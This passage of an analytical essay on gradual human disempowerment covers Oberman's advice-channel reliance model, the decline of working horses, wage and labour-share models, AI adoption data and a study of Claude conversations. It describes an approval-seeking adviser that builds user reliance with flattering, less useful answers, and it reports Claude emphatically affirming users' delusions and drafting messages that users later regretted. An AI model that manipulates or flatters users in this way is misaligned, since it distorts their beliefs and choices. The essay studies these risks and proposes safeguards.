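The doctors could decide for themselves whether each mark on the screen was a growth. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks how much control people can lose to a machine that only gives advice, which they are always free to ignore. In this model, reliance is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes from one round of advice to the next:

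next reliance = (1 − fading) × reliance + growth × (1 − reliance)

Reliance has a high growth rate when the adviser's messages are flattering or engaging, and the rate may be zero when the adviser gives a plain, helpful answer. Growth applies only to behaviour that does not yet follow the advice, so reliance rises quickly at first and then more slowly. Fading is the share of existing reliance that wears off each round.

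In one of Oberman's examples, growth is 10% and fading is 5%. A person who starts with no reliance reaches 10% after the first round. In the second round, 5% of that fades, which is half a point, and growth adds 10% of the remaining 90, which is nine points, bringing reliance to 18.5%. It is 25.7% after three rounds and 53.5% after ten, and it levels off at two-thirds, where growth and fading cancel out. If the adviser gives only plain answers after the tenth round, reliance fades but is still 32% ten rounds later.

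Oberman measures a person's power by what they can be sure of getting whatever the adviser says. Suppose someone who always chose a hard, worthwhile task over an easy, worthless one when alone now follows an adviser's recommendation 53.5% of the time. If the hard task is worth 1 and the easy one 0, they can be sure of only 0.465 a round on average, because the adviser may recommend the easy task. An adviser that always recommended the hard task would do no harm, but the guarantee would still be 0.465, because the person could not follow the advice less often if it changed.

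An adviser that seeks approval rather than power can still have a reason to build reliance, if people who rely on it rate its answers more highly. In another of Oberman's examples, a message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it lowers the adviser's approval by 0.1 points now. It also raises reliance by one percentage point, which increases approval by up to 0.01 points in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. Building reliance at the start of a 15-round conversation later adds about 0.097 points in total, which is less than the 0.1 lost. In a 16-round conversation it adds about 0.102, so the same adviser with the same goal would build reliance only in the longer conversation.

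A safety check before release would miss this, because reliance starts low and each message looks harmless. Oberman finds that a fixed limit on the adviser's influence reduces how much control a person can lose, and that wiping that influence often enough removes the adviser's incentive to build reliance. In practice, wiping it would mean keeping conversations short and storing no memory between them. Both measures make the adviser less useful, and neither undoes what the person has already done on its advice.

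Oberman calls the equation a caricature, and its growth and fading rates are illustrative, not estimated from real users. The model uses a single number for reliance, although someone might trust an AI about driving routes and ignore it about money. It assumes people either follow the AI's advice or do what they would have done anyway, so they never use the advice to form a better plan of their own. It also leaves out changes in what people want, which Kulveit considers one of the main dangers.

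People in the model are also too passive. They cannot decide to rely on the adviser less, and a terrible answer doesn't reduce their reliance beyond the usual fading, whereas real users often stop trusting a source that has embarrassed them. But the model is too optimistic in keeping people's own ability the same however long they go without using it. If the Polish result is real, wiping the adviser's memory would reduce their reliance but leave them worse at deciding alone.

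### Keeping delegation reversible

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people who delegate to machines may still keep effective decision rights, replacements for those machines, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Such rights are of little use unless people have enough skill to take over or judge the work, something to fall back on, and practice in switching over.

Lost skill usually comes back faster than it took to learn, but relearning takes time. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) argues that the real danger is that people may have to take over when there is no time to relearn. The paper proposes a theory and has no new data, but the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 illustrates the danger. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots put the aircraft into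 a stall, and less than four and a half minutes later it hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

Some skills also last better than others. In "The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit", Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with some of the automation turned off. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. People need these mental skills to stay in control of a machine, so practising only the physical task would not be enough.

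Part-time practice may not be enough either. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their procedures without AI after it arrived, and still found fewer adenomas. If AI caused the decline, regular practice without it did not protect their skill. A longer break might work better, as the Norwegian result suggests, but nobody has compared the two.

A bigger problem arises when the people who learned without the machine retire. Skilled doctors can recover a lost habit, but someone trained only with AI may never have formed it. One small study is mildly encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, examined the independent work of six doctors and concluded that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies. Institutions can also revive a skill while someone can still teach it. In 2015 the US Naval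 Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars in case satellite navigation failed or came under attack.

A good fallback makes switching a machine off less disruptive, which is the best answer to Kaczynski. In June 2017, malware disabled the computers of the shipping company Maersk. Its chairman later said that the company rebuilt its network in ten days and that shipping volumes dropped by only about 20%, because staff did the work by hand. Maersk still employed people who knew how to move cargo. It was also lucky that a copy of one essential part of its network survived on a computer in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline before the malware could reach it. No other copy survived.

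A company with fully automated ships and ports would have no staff who could take over if the AI system running them failed. It could keep a second AI system in reserve, but that would be a poor fallback if both ran on the same model or in the same data centre, since one fault could disable both. A simpler system that moved half the cargo might be more useful, if people understood it well enough to run it themselves.

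Rehearsals would show whether a fallback worked. An organisation could switch its AI off on a set date, make people do the job, and time how long they took to reach an acceptable standard. It could then compare that time with how long the service can safely run badly or not at all, which might be weeks for a tax office but is minutes for an aircraft. If people need longer than that, the delegation is not reversible in practice, even if the contract says it is. Rehearsals would also keep the authority to intervene in regular use, unlike the British monarch's power to dismiss a government.

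All this costs money, so competition would discourage it unless every company had to do it. Airlines have to send their pilots back to the simulator regularly, so none gains an advantage by skipping the training. A similar rule could cover hospitals, banks and power companies. It would be harder to apply to armies or rival states, which have no common regulator.

Sahoo proposes requiring people to make certain important government decisions themselves, even if machines would be faster, because the ability to deliberate fades when nobody uses it. This would work for decisions that people can make reasonably well, such as where to build a hospital, but practice would not help with work that no human has ever been able to do, such as balancing a machine-designed power grid that changes its settings thousands of times a second. In that case, people could keep control only by having another machine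 ready to take over, or by keeping a simpler grid that they could run themselves, which would waste more power.

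## Can a population live on after its work is gone?

People who had lost both their role and their control might still survive if somebody wanted them around, as horses have in the United States. The country still has millions of horses, though engines took over nearly all of their work within about fifty years and few now do farm work. Writers on AI mostly cite the horses' loss of work as a warning.

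### What happened to working horses

Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007) puts the number of horses and mules at 26.5 million in 1915 and 3.1 million in 1960, a fall of 88%. The 1960 figure is probably too low, because the US Department of Agriculture did not allow for horses kept for pleasure.

For centuries, new technology did not make horses redundant. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a post on LessWrong, gives two English examples. A horse could pull about fifty times as much on a canal as on a road, but cheaper transport led people to send far more goods, and total demand for horses held steady or grew. Railways then ruined the long-distance coaches. Twenty-nine coaches ran daily between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one in 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses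 working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

The internal combustion engine had a different effect because it could eventually do almost everything a horse did. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites a study from the American South in which tractors cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half compared with mules. Horses and tractors still worked side by side for decades (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*). In 1940 most farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. By 1956, two-thirds of the farms that used work animals used them on fewer than ten days a year.

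Most redundant horses did not go to slaughter. By Csorba's figures, federally inspected plants slaughtered about 3.4 million horses and mules between 1940 and 1958, while the number on farms fell by 11.4 million. Many farmers kept their old animals, partly out of affection, and did not replace them when they died. Slaughter rose from the equivalent of 6% of the yearly fall in numbers in 1940 to 49% in 1956, and most of the meat became dog and cat food.

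The horse population later recovered because people enjoyed riding. An industry study from 2005 put the total at 9.2 million. According to US Equestrian's *Most Comprehensive Horse Study Ever*, 3.9 million of these were used for recreation, 2.7 million for shows and 0.8 million for racing.

Part of that recovery has since reversed. USDA counted 4.0 million horses and ponies on farms in 2007, but only 2.4 million in its *2022 Census of Agriculture*. The census misses horses on small private properties, and the American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact of the Horse Industry in the USA* estimates that the country has 6.65 million in all. The council lobbies for the industry, and Kilby notes that larger numbers help its case. Foal registrations fell by 55% between 2001 and 2022, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry*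 (2024), which partly attributes the drop to the recession that began in 2007. Horses kept for pleasure depend on what their owners can afford.

Wild horses on federal land have no owners. Until the 1960s, people could capture them to sell as pet food or shoot them to save grass for cattle. Congress protected them in 1971, and by 2006 about 32,000 wild horses and burros lived on the western ranges, with another 26,000 in government holding facilities. Because free herds can double in five years, officials limit their numbers by removing animals and using contraceptives. In December 2004 Congress allowed the unrestricted sale of animals that nobody would adopt, to avoid the cost of caring for them for life.

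### Leontief's comparison

The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that "man's role as the most important factor in the production process will decrease", as the role of horses in farming had. In a 1982 passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he explained why earlier experience might be a poor guide. Older machines had replaced muscle, but computers were starting to do mental work, first the simple tasks and then harder ones.

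The failure of earlier predictions that machines would replace workers is weak evidence about a machine that can do every job. Many economists regard the comparison between workers and horses as a failed prediction because American unemployment passed 10% in 1982 and then fell. But anyone who predicted the end of the working horse before 1900 would also have looked foolish, even though machines later replaced horses.

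The comparison is weaker as a guide to survival, because horses had no savings to live on when they earned less than their keep, could not vote, and mostly bred only when people chose. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that wages may collapse, possibly below what people need to live, but expect most people to be much better off because of other income, such as returns on investments. All three are founders of Barnett's automation company, so they have a stake in this view, which is also more reassuring for people who own something. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorest half of the world's adults held about 2% of its wealth. Most of them would have to rely on the state or on relatives if wages collapsed.

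A protective law guarantees little to a population that cannot defend the law. Congress protected the wild horses, for example, but later weakened that protection to save money. Unlike the horses, people could vote against such a change, but only as long as elections still decided the law.

Control over breeding is the difference between horses and people that matters most for physical extinction. Horse numbers fell mainly because owners stopped breeding replacements, and nobody has that power over people. Anyone who gained it would already control much more than the economy.

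### How wages could fall below subsistence

Comparative advantage, which leads some economists to expect that people will always find paid work, did not save the horse. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows why. Suppose that in a day a horse can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight, and a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the tractor gives up 10 ton-miles of haulage, while the horse gives up only 5. If the farmer keeps the horse, it should therefore plough, which frees the tractor to haul an extra 10 ton-miles a day. But if the extra haulage earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

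Hay prices halved between 1910 and 1930, which delayed the horses' decline but did not stop it. In the comments, the post's author suggests that cheaper hay was not enough because shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not get cheaper. Another commenter adds that horses became less useful as towns rebuilt their roads for cars. Human workers could face a similar problem if they worked mostly alongside machines and firms organised the work to suit the machines.

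In "Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment" (2018), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered a modern version of Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that a growing population would press on the food supply and keep wages near subsistence. In their version, the growing population consists of machines, which compete with people for scarce resources such as land and energy. Korinek and Stiglitz thought governments could keep people from ending up worse off by taxing those who gained and compensating everyone else.

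Matthew Barnett gives the argument a simple mathematical form in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He assumes that AI can do every job, so that each new AI adds to the supply of labour. Output Y depends on technology A, labour L, capital K and land W:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

The exponents measure how much each input contributes. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of g while land stays fixed, the wage changes by a factor of g⁻ᶜ. With c at 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital halves the wage, unless better technology offsets the fall.

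Barnett expects technology to keep up for many years, so wages could rise at first, but he does not think it can keep up forever. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, wages would fall towards the cost of running an AI. When people were the only workers, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers would starve and the survivors could ask for more. If an AI could do the same work on less energy than a person needs, wages could stay too low to live on.

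Barnett guesses there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The formula does not produce these odds. If land matters as little as in the example, a shortage of it could hardly make wages crash by 2045. A shortage of capital could lower wages faster, because computers may be quicker to build than factories or railways. If a was 0.6 and the supply of labour grew tenfold while everything else stayed the same, the wage would fall by about 60%. Barnett also thinks that regulation, or customers who prefer to deal with humans, could keep wages up.

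Projections for the next few years are much milder. In the most extreme of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. Wages for mental work are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while other wages grow faster than they would have without it.

### How labour could lose its share without losing its wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also assumes that AI can do all work, but does not expect wages to collapse. In his model, a person's work is worth what it would cost to have computers do it. If replacing a nurse for one shift takes $200 worth of computing power, a hospital will not pay her more than $200. But it may pay her close to that, because hiring her frees the computers for other work.

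Labour's share of national income still tends to zero, because computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not keep pace. Restrepo shows that the share cannot exceed

human computing / (human computing + machine computing)

where human computing is the computing power needed to replace everyone's work. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the top of that range, eight billion people amount to about 8 × 10²⁷, several million times the roughly 10²¹ that he gives for all of today's computers. If computers ever reached a hundred times the human total, labour's share could be at most about 1%, even if no wage had fallen.

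Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. AI would eventually be able to do all the bottleneck work, though people might still do some of it alongside the machines. People might also keep working in hospitality and live performance, much as horses are still used for racing and pony rides. The cost of automating these jobs would still cap their wages.

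He also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before. Some workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If their work were worth less than that in the new economy, moving them into the zone would raise total output, and a competitive market would already have moved them.

The argument applies only to total wages. One worker could earn far less while another earned far more, and a sudden advance in AI could cut the pay of a whole trade. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument also fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them. He replies that AI would help to increase the supply of both, and that the combined income from labour, land and other scarce resources would rise in any case. Landowners would benefit from that rise, but their tenants might not.

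Barnett and Restrepo therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both think the wage can be no higher than the cost of a machine that does the same job. In Restrepo's main model, only computing power and human skill are scarce, so doubling the computing power eventually doubles output, and each unit of computing power stays as valuable as before. In Barnett's, land or energy runs short, so each extra machine adds less than the last, which lowers the value of the work and therefore the human wage.

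*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies Restrepo's model to reflect Hans Moravec's observation that physical skills are often harder to automate than reasoning. In the modified model, labour keeps a positive share of income however much computing power grows. This result holds only while some essential physical tasks still need people, so it would fail if cheap robots could do all of those tasks.

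Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest that Restrepo's paper formalises an old argument about why a vastly superior AI might keep humans around. Even an AI as far above people as people are above ants could gain from trading with humans, because it would have better uses for its own time. But people do not trade with ants, because dealing with them would be more trouble than it was worth. Duvenaud makes the same objection about human workers, and Restrepo's model does not include the trouble of dealing with people.

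### When higher incomes buy less land

Relative disempowerment can become absolute even while incomes rise, as in Duvenaud's example of soaring land prices. A much smaller price increase than in that example could be enough. If incomes double while richer bidders push land rents up tenfold, a given share of income will rent only one-fifth as much land as before.

How much this hurts people depends on the share of their income they spend on land. A family that earns $40,000 a year might spend $10,000 of it, directly or through the price of food, on the land that houses and feeds it. After the change it earns $80,000, but the same land costs $100,000. If the family had spent only $4,000, the land would now cost $40,000, leaving $40,000 for everything else, up from $36,000. If other prices stay the same, families that spend less than a ninth of their income on land come out ahead. Those that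 spend more than a fifth can no longer afford the land they had.

The example applies to goods that depend on something in limited supply, such as food, timber, fresh water and housing in popular areas. It would apply to energy too if machines used nearly all of it. Films, software and medical advice need very little land, so they could keep getting cheaper. Technology can also change what a good depends on. Crops grown indoors under lamps, for instance, need little land but a lot of electricity. Leisure horses already face this pressure, and Kilby wondered whether rising land costs would make riding a hobby for the rich.

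Laws could prevent much of the harm. People who owned their land would not pay the higher rents, although a tax on its market value could still force them out, as Duvenaud fears. California has limited that risk since 1978 by capping the rise in a property's taxable value at 2% a year until it changes hands. British Columbia has reserved much of its farmland for farming since 1973, even where developers would pay far more for it. A government could also tax land rents and divide the money equally, so that everyone's income rose when rents did.

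Each of these laws would have to hold against the richest bidders in the economy. The laws could protect people who had lost their role, as long as those people still had some control or a government that wanted to protect them.

### Falling births

A population can also die out without AI killing anyone, if people live out their lives but have too few children. Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy of ways AI could cause the deaths of all or nearly all humans leaves this out.

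More than half of all countries have fewer than 2.1 births per woman, roughly the number needed to keep a population stable without immigration. South Korea had about 0.75 in 2024. But birth rates began falling long before modern AI, and the usual explanations include contraception, education, the cost of raising children and better job prospects for women. The last explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that losing a role reduces births, since women had fewer children as their role in the paid economy grew.

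Studies of job loss give mixed results on birth rates. In "When Work Disappears" (2019), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that marriages and births declined in parts of the United States where import competition cost men factory jobs. Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, in "Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility", found fewer marriages in American regions that adopted more industrial robots. Married couples there had fewer children, but births outside marriage rose and the overall birth rate did not change.

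Neither study can show what would happen if everyone lost their work but stayed comfortable, because people in these regions lost income as well as jobs, and most people around them were still working. With more time and money, people might have more children, or they might prefer AI companions to human partners and have fewer. There is no sound evidence yet that losing humanity's economic role would lower births.

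Even if the population did decline, it would do so slowly. At about 1.4 births per woman, each generation is roughly two-thirds the size of the one before. At that rate, eight billion people would take about 22 generations, or more than six centuries, to shrink to one million. Meanwhile, communities with large families would make up a growing share of the population. The Amish, many of whom still farm with horses, double in number about every twenty years.

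## How far has the loss of role gone?

People still do most of the world's paid work, so if humanity is losing its role, the loss is at an early stage. Kulveit and colleagues proposed that researchers track it through indicators of human influence over the economy, culture and politics, but most of these are not measured regularly.

| Proposed measure | Does anyone collect it? |
|---|---|
| Labour share | Yes, every quarter in the United States |
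| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and other capital | No official figures |
| Share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes | No, though some surveys ask what firms use AI for |
| AI spending that nobody supervises | No |
| Share of widely read or watched material that AI made | Occasional private estimates |
| How common and how deep relationships with AI are | Occasional studies, some by AI companies |
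| Complexity of legislation | Occasional academic studies |
| AI's part in courts, policymaking and security | No regular count |
| Whether democratic methods still affect outcomes | Occasional academic studies |

AI's share of GDP would be hard to calculate. If a law firm replaces a clerk with a software subscription, part of her wage becomes the firm's profit and part becomes the software company's revenue. National accounts do not distinguish income from AI and income from other software or machines.

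The cultural estimates mostly measure what AI produces, which can differ greatly from what people read. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new English-language articles on the web, but it found that search engines rarely showed the AI-written ones.

Political losses are hard to measure because researchers don't agree on how much influence the public had before AI. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion polls with the outcomes of nearly 1,800 American policy questions. They found that average citizens' views had almost no independent effect on what the government did. Other researchers dispute this, partly because average and rich Americans usually want the same things. But if the finding is right, evidence that the public had no influence in 2030 would not show that AI was the cause. Long laws are an equally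 doubtful sign that people have lost their role, since most people already couldn't follow the tax code before AI.

### The labour share

Kulveit and colleagues write that about 60% of American GDP has gone to workers for over a century. The two main official measures of workers' share are now well below 60%.

| Workers' share of | Peak | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of businesses other than farms | 66.2% in late 1960 | 53.0% |
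| Gross domestic income | About 58% in 1970 | 49.6% |

The first measure comes from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), where 53.0% is the lowest figure since the series began in 1947. The second counts only employees' pay and benefits. According to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of the country's income. Gross domestic income is about $33 trillion, so employees would receive roughly $2.8 trillion more a year at the 1970 share.

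Neither figure is directly comparable with the 60%, because the businesses in the first measure produce only about three-quarters of GDP and the second leaves out what the owners of unincorporated businesses earn. The difference between 60% and 53% therefore doesn't measure the effect of AI.

Most of the fall also came too early for current AI to have caused it. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the share for nonfarm businesses, which has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. The drop from that range to 53.0% accounts for one to four of the about 13 points lost since 1960.

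Economists blame the longer decline on several things, including cheaper computers, imports, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the growth of a few very productive firms. Part of the decline may also come from accounting, because more law firms and hedge funds now pass their profits directly to their partners, and the Commerce Department counts that money as profit even when the partners earned it by working.

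AI may already be contributing to the recent drop in labour's share without replacing many people. Technology companies have made enormous profits from the building of data centres, and they employ few workers for their size. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees. Profits like these lower labour's share even if no worker has lost a job to a machine. Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, suggests that AI also has a more direct effect because it can do some tasks that used to earn people high salaries. A computer science graduate might still find work, but at lower pay.

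The productivity figures show little sign of such replacement. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, faster than in the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947. According to Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the surprising productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*).

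Hourly pay and benefits still rose by 1.0% after inflation in the year to the third quarter, though economists expected wages to grow more slowly than prices in November. A falling labour share with slowly rising pay looks like relative disempowerment on a small scale. Restrepo's model also predicts this pattern on the way to a labour share near zero, so the labour share alone cannot show whether wages will fall.

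### Firms and young workers

Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 American businesses on their use of AI, rotating them so that each firm answers once every twelve weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by Kent Applied, a consultancy that sells AI services, puts the figure at 24.6% in the round that ended on 4 October, up from 17.3% the previous November.

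Comparisons with earlier years are misleading because the Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025. It used to ask whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, and now asks about AI use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that uses a chatbot to write its job advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

Large firms use AI much more than small ones. In the results by firm size that Willison (2026) charts in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use it, averaged over six rounds. The share of firms using AI therefore understates the share of people who work at one that does. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

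Figures from other surveys are much higher because the firms and questions differ. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of the firms actively used AI. But the executives used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5%.

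The closest we have to a measure of AI's part in company decisions is a survey of 2,473 small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. These owners are not typical, since 86% of them use AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 42% of the users now apply it to financial analysis and business planning, up from 18% in 2024. About 74% of users have no formal policy on how their staff use AI, so most have no written rule about when a person must decide. Still, 84% of users reported no change in their workforce, while 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them.

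The clearest sign of people losing work to AI is among workers just starting out. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development, was 19% below that of their peers, compared with 13% in their first estimate a year earlier. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall.

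The main rival explanation is interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising them sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic then stopped recruiting, which hurt beginners most. To account for this, the Stanford team compares jobs within the same firm, so that a firm's general troubles affect both sides of the comparison. This removes only part of the problem, because expensive borrowing could lead a firm to postpone its software projects but keep its receptionists. The gap kept growing after the Fed started cutting rates in September 2024, which supports the AI explanation but doesn't settle the question, because hiring can take a long time to respond.

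If AI is the cause, the harm could go beyond the lost jobs. People learn most trades by doing the simple work first, so a firm that stops hiring beginners may later have nobody experienced enough to check the machines. Hospitals could face the same problem if young doctors trained only with AI.

### AI research

AI has taken over more of the work at AI companies than almost anywhere else, by those companies' own account. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Google has reported higher shares since. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

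The share of code people write is an imperfect measure of their role. Programs write a lot of routine code, such as tests, and an engineer who writes 20% of the lines may have made most of the important choices about the other 80%. So Anthropic has also tried to estimate who directs the work. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

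These companies measured themselves, and the figures make the product they sell look impressive. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate who led the work. An outsider with access to a random sample of projects could check the ratings, but nobody has done this for any published figure.

OpenAI claimed in the same month to have an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". If both statements are true, researchers are giving up part of their role, running experiments, while keeping control over which questions to ask.

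But the statement only specifies who decides, not how well they could decide without AI. If AI runs the experiments, summarises the results and suggests what to try next, the people who set priorities could end up like Christiano's mayor. It would help to know how often they reject the AI's suggestions, and whether they are right when they do.

### Conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* is the largest study so far of whether ordinary use of AI weakens people's control over their own lives. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

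The paper calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are wrong, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might tell them that the forest is scrubland, or pressure them into caring less about nature than they otherwise would. Or, because they are busy, they might send the council a letter drafted by the AI that does not say what they think.

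By this definition, losing a skill does not in itself disempower someone. A person who can no longer steer by the stars but has satellite navigation is no less empowered. Asking for advice does not disempower someone either, so long as they end up with true beliefs and act on their own values.

Researchers can rarely tell from a conversation what a user truly values, so the paper mostly measures potential, meaning features of a conversation that could disempower someone. The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A more capable version then rated the rest for each kind of distortion, using the levels none, mild, moderate and severe. The researchers saw summaries of groups of conversations, which protected users' privacy.

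Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might severely distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically a user described being followed or chosen by God, and Claude agreed emphatically. Severe distortion of values and severe distortion of actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, the paper's illustrative figure, there would be 76,000 cases a day of severe reality distortion alone.

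The paper also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. Most of these users went on believing it. In 0.018% of conversations, users had acted against their values on Claude's advice, often by sending a message it had written, and many regretted it. These figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude.

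The ratings are less precise than the percentages suggest. More than 95% of Claude's scores were within one level of the human score on a four-level scale, but that includes any conversation Claude rated "moderate" and a person rated "severe". Severe cases are so rare that if Claude wrongly marked one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe reality cases. The filter would also have missed roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations.

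To look for change over time, the paper used a different set of conversations, those that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 at about that time, but the paper does not claim that they caused the increase. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters.

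Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. AI companies use ratings like these in training, so a model could learn to flatter users and take over their decisions, as in Oberman's example of an adviser that seeks approval. In the paper's tests, a system trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes chose the more disempowering answer.

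The link to gradual disempowerment is indirect. If the human-AI teams that the paper expects to win out pass on work that does not reflect their human members' values, more and more of what the economy and culture produce will drift away from what anyone wants. This could happen even if people still nominally held every job.

The study does not show such a drift. It rates single conversations, so it cannot follow one person for a year, and it covers one company's consumer product for one week. Its definition also leaves out power, so a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values within it counts as empowered. So would a population that had lost its influence but understood this.

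About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Yet software development made up about 40% of all use, and AI companies say it is the work they have handed over to AI fastest. People could therefore lose nearly all of their role in a profession even if conversations about it score low on this measure.

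### What a measure of control would look like

All these figures measure how much people delegate to machines. Kulveit and colleagues, Davidson, and Barnett all expect delegation to rise, but Davidson thinks people can stay in charge, and Barnett would not much mind if they did not. Faster growth in delegation would not show who was right, though it might change someone's view of when the dispute will matter.

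CBS News suggests keeping detailed indicators of the work people cede to AI, such as how many call-centre workers it displaces. These would be useful, but the article also quotes Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, on the question of control. She asks what happens when something goes wrong and no human can fix it.

One way to measure how far the loss of role has gone is to count how often organisations take work back from machines, and how long they take to do it. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an automated voice system was answering calls. The workers' union challenged the decision, and in August the bank apologised and said the workers could stay. The reversal was easy because they had not yet left and had a union to speak for them. A year later, the bank might have had to recruit and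 train replacements.

Governments can be much slower. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme estimated welfare recipients' earnings with a simple formula, not AI, and demanded money back from them. Officials had largely automated it by 2016, and complaints began almost at once. The government abandoned the formula only in November 2019, days before it conceded in court that one of the debts was unlawful. People got the decision reversed, but it took about three years, and they needed lawyers, journalists and courts that did not depend on the same software.

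An official survey could ask firms whether they had reversed a decision delegated to AI in the past year, who ordered the reversal, and whether the AI's owner or supplier could have refused it. It could also ask how long the firm could operate with its AI switched off. Answers from firms that had rehearsed this would be far more reliable, since the others would be guessing.

The share of AI recommendations that people overrule is easier to collect but harder to interpret. If a benefits office rejects one recommendation in a thousand, the AI may be very accurate, or the staff may be approving everything without reading it. Airports check whether security screeners are paying attention by sometimes adding a false image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, and supervisors see whether the screener notices. An auditor could test the benefits staff in the same way by slipping wrong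 recommendations into their queue, recording how many they caught, and stopping the rest before they affected anyone.
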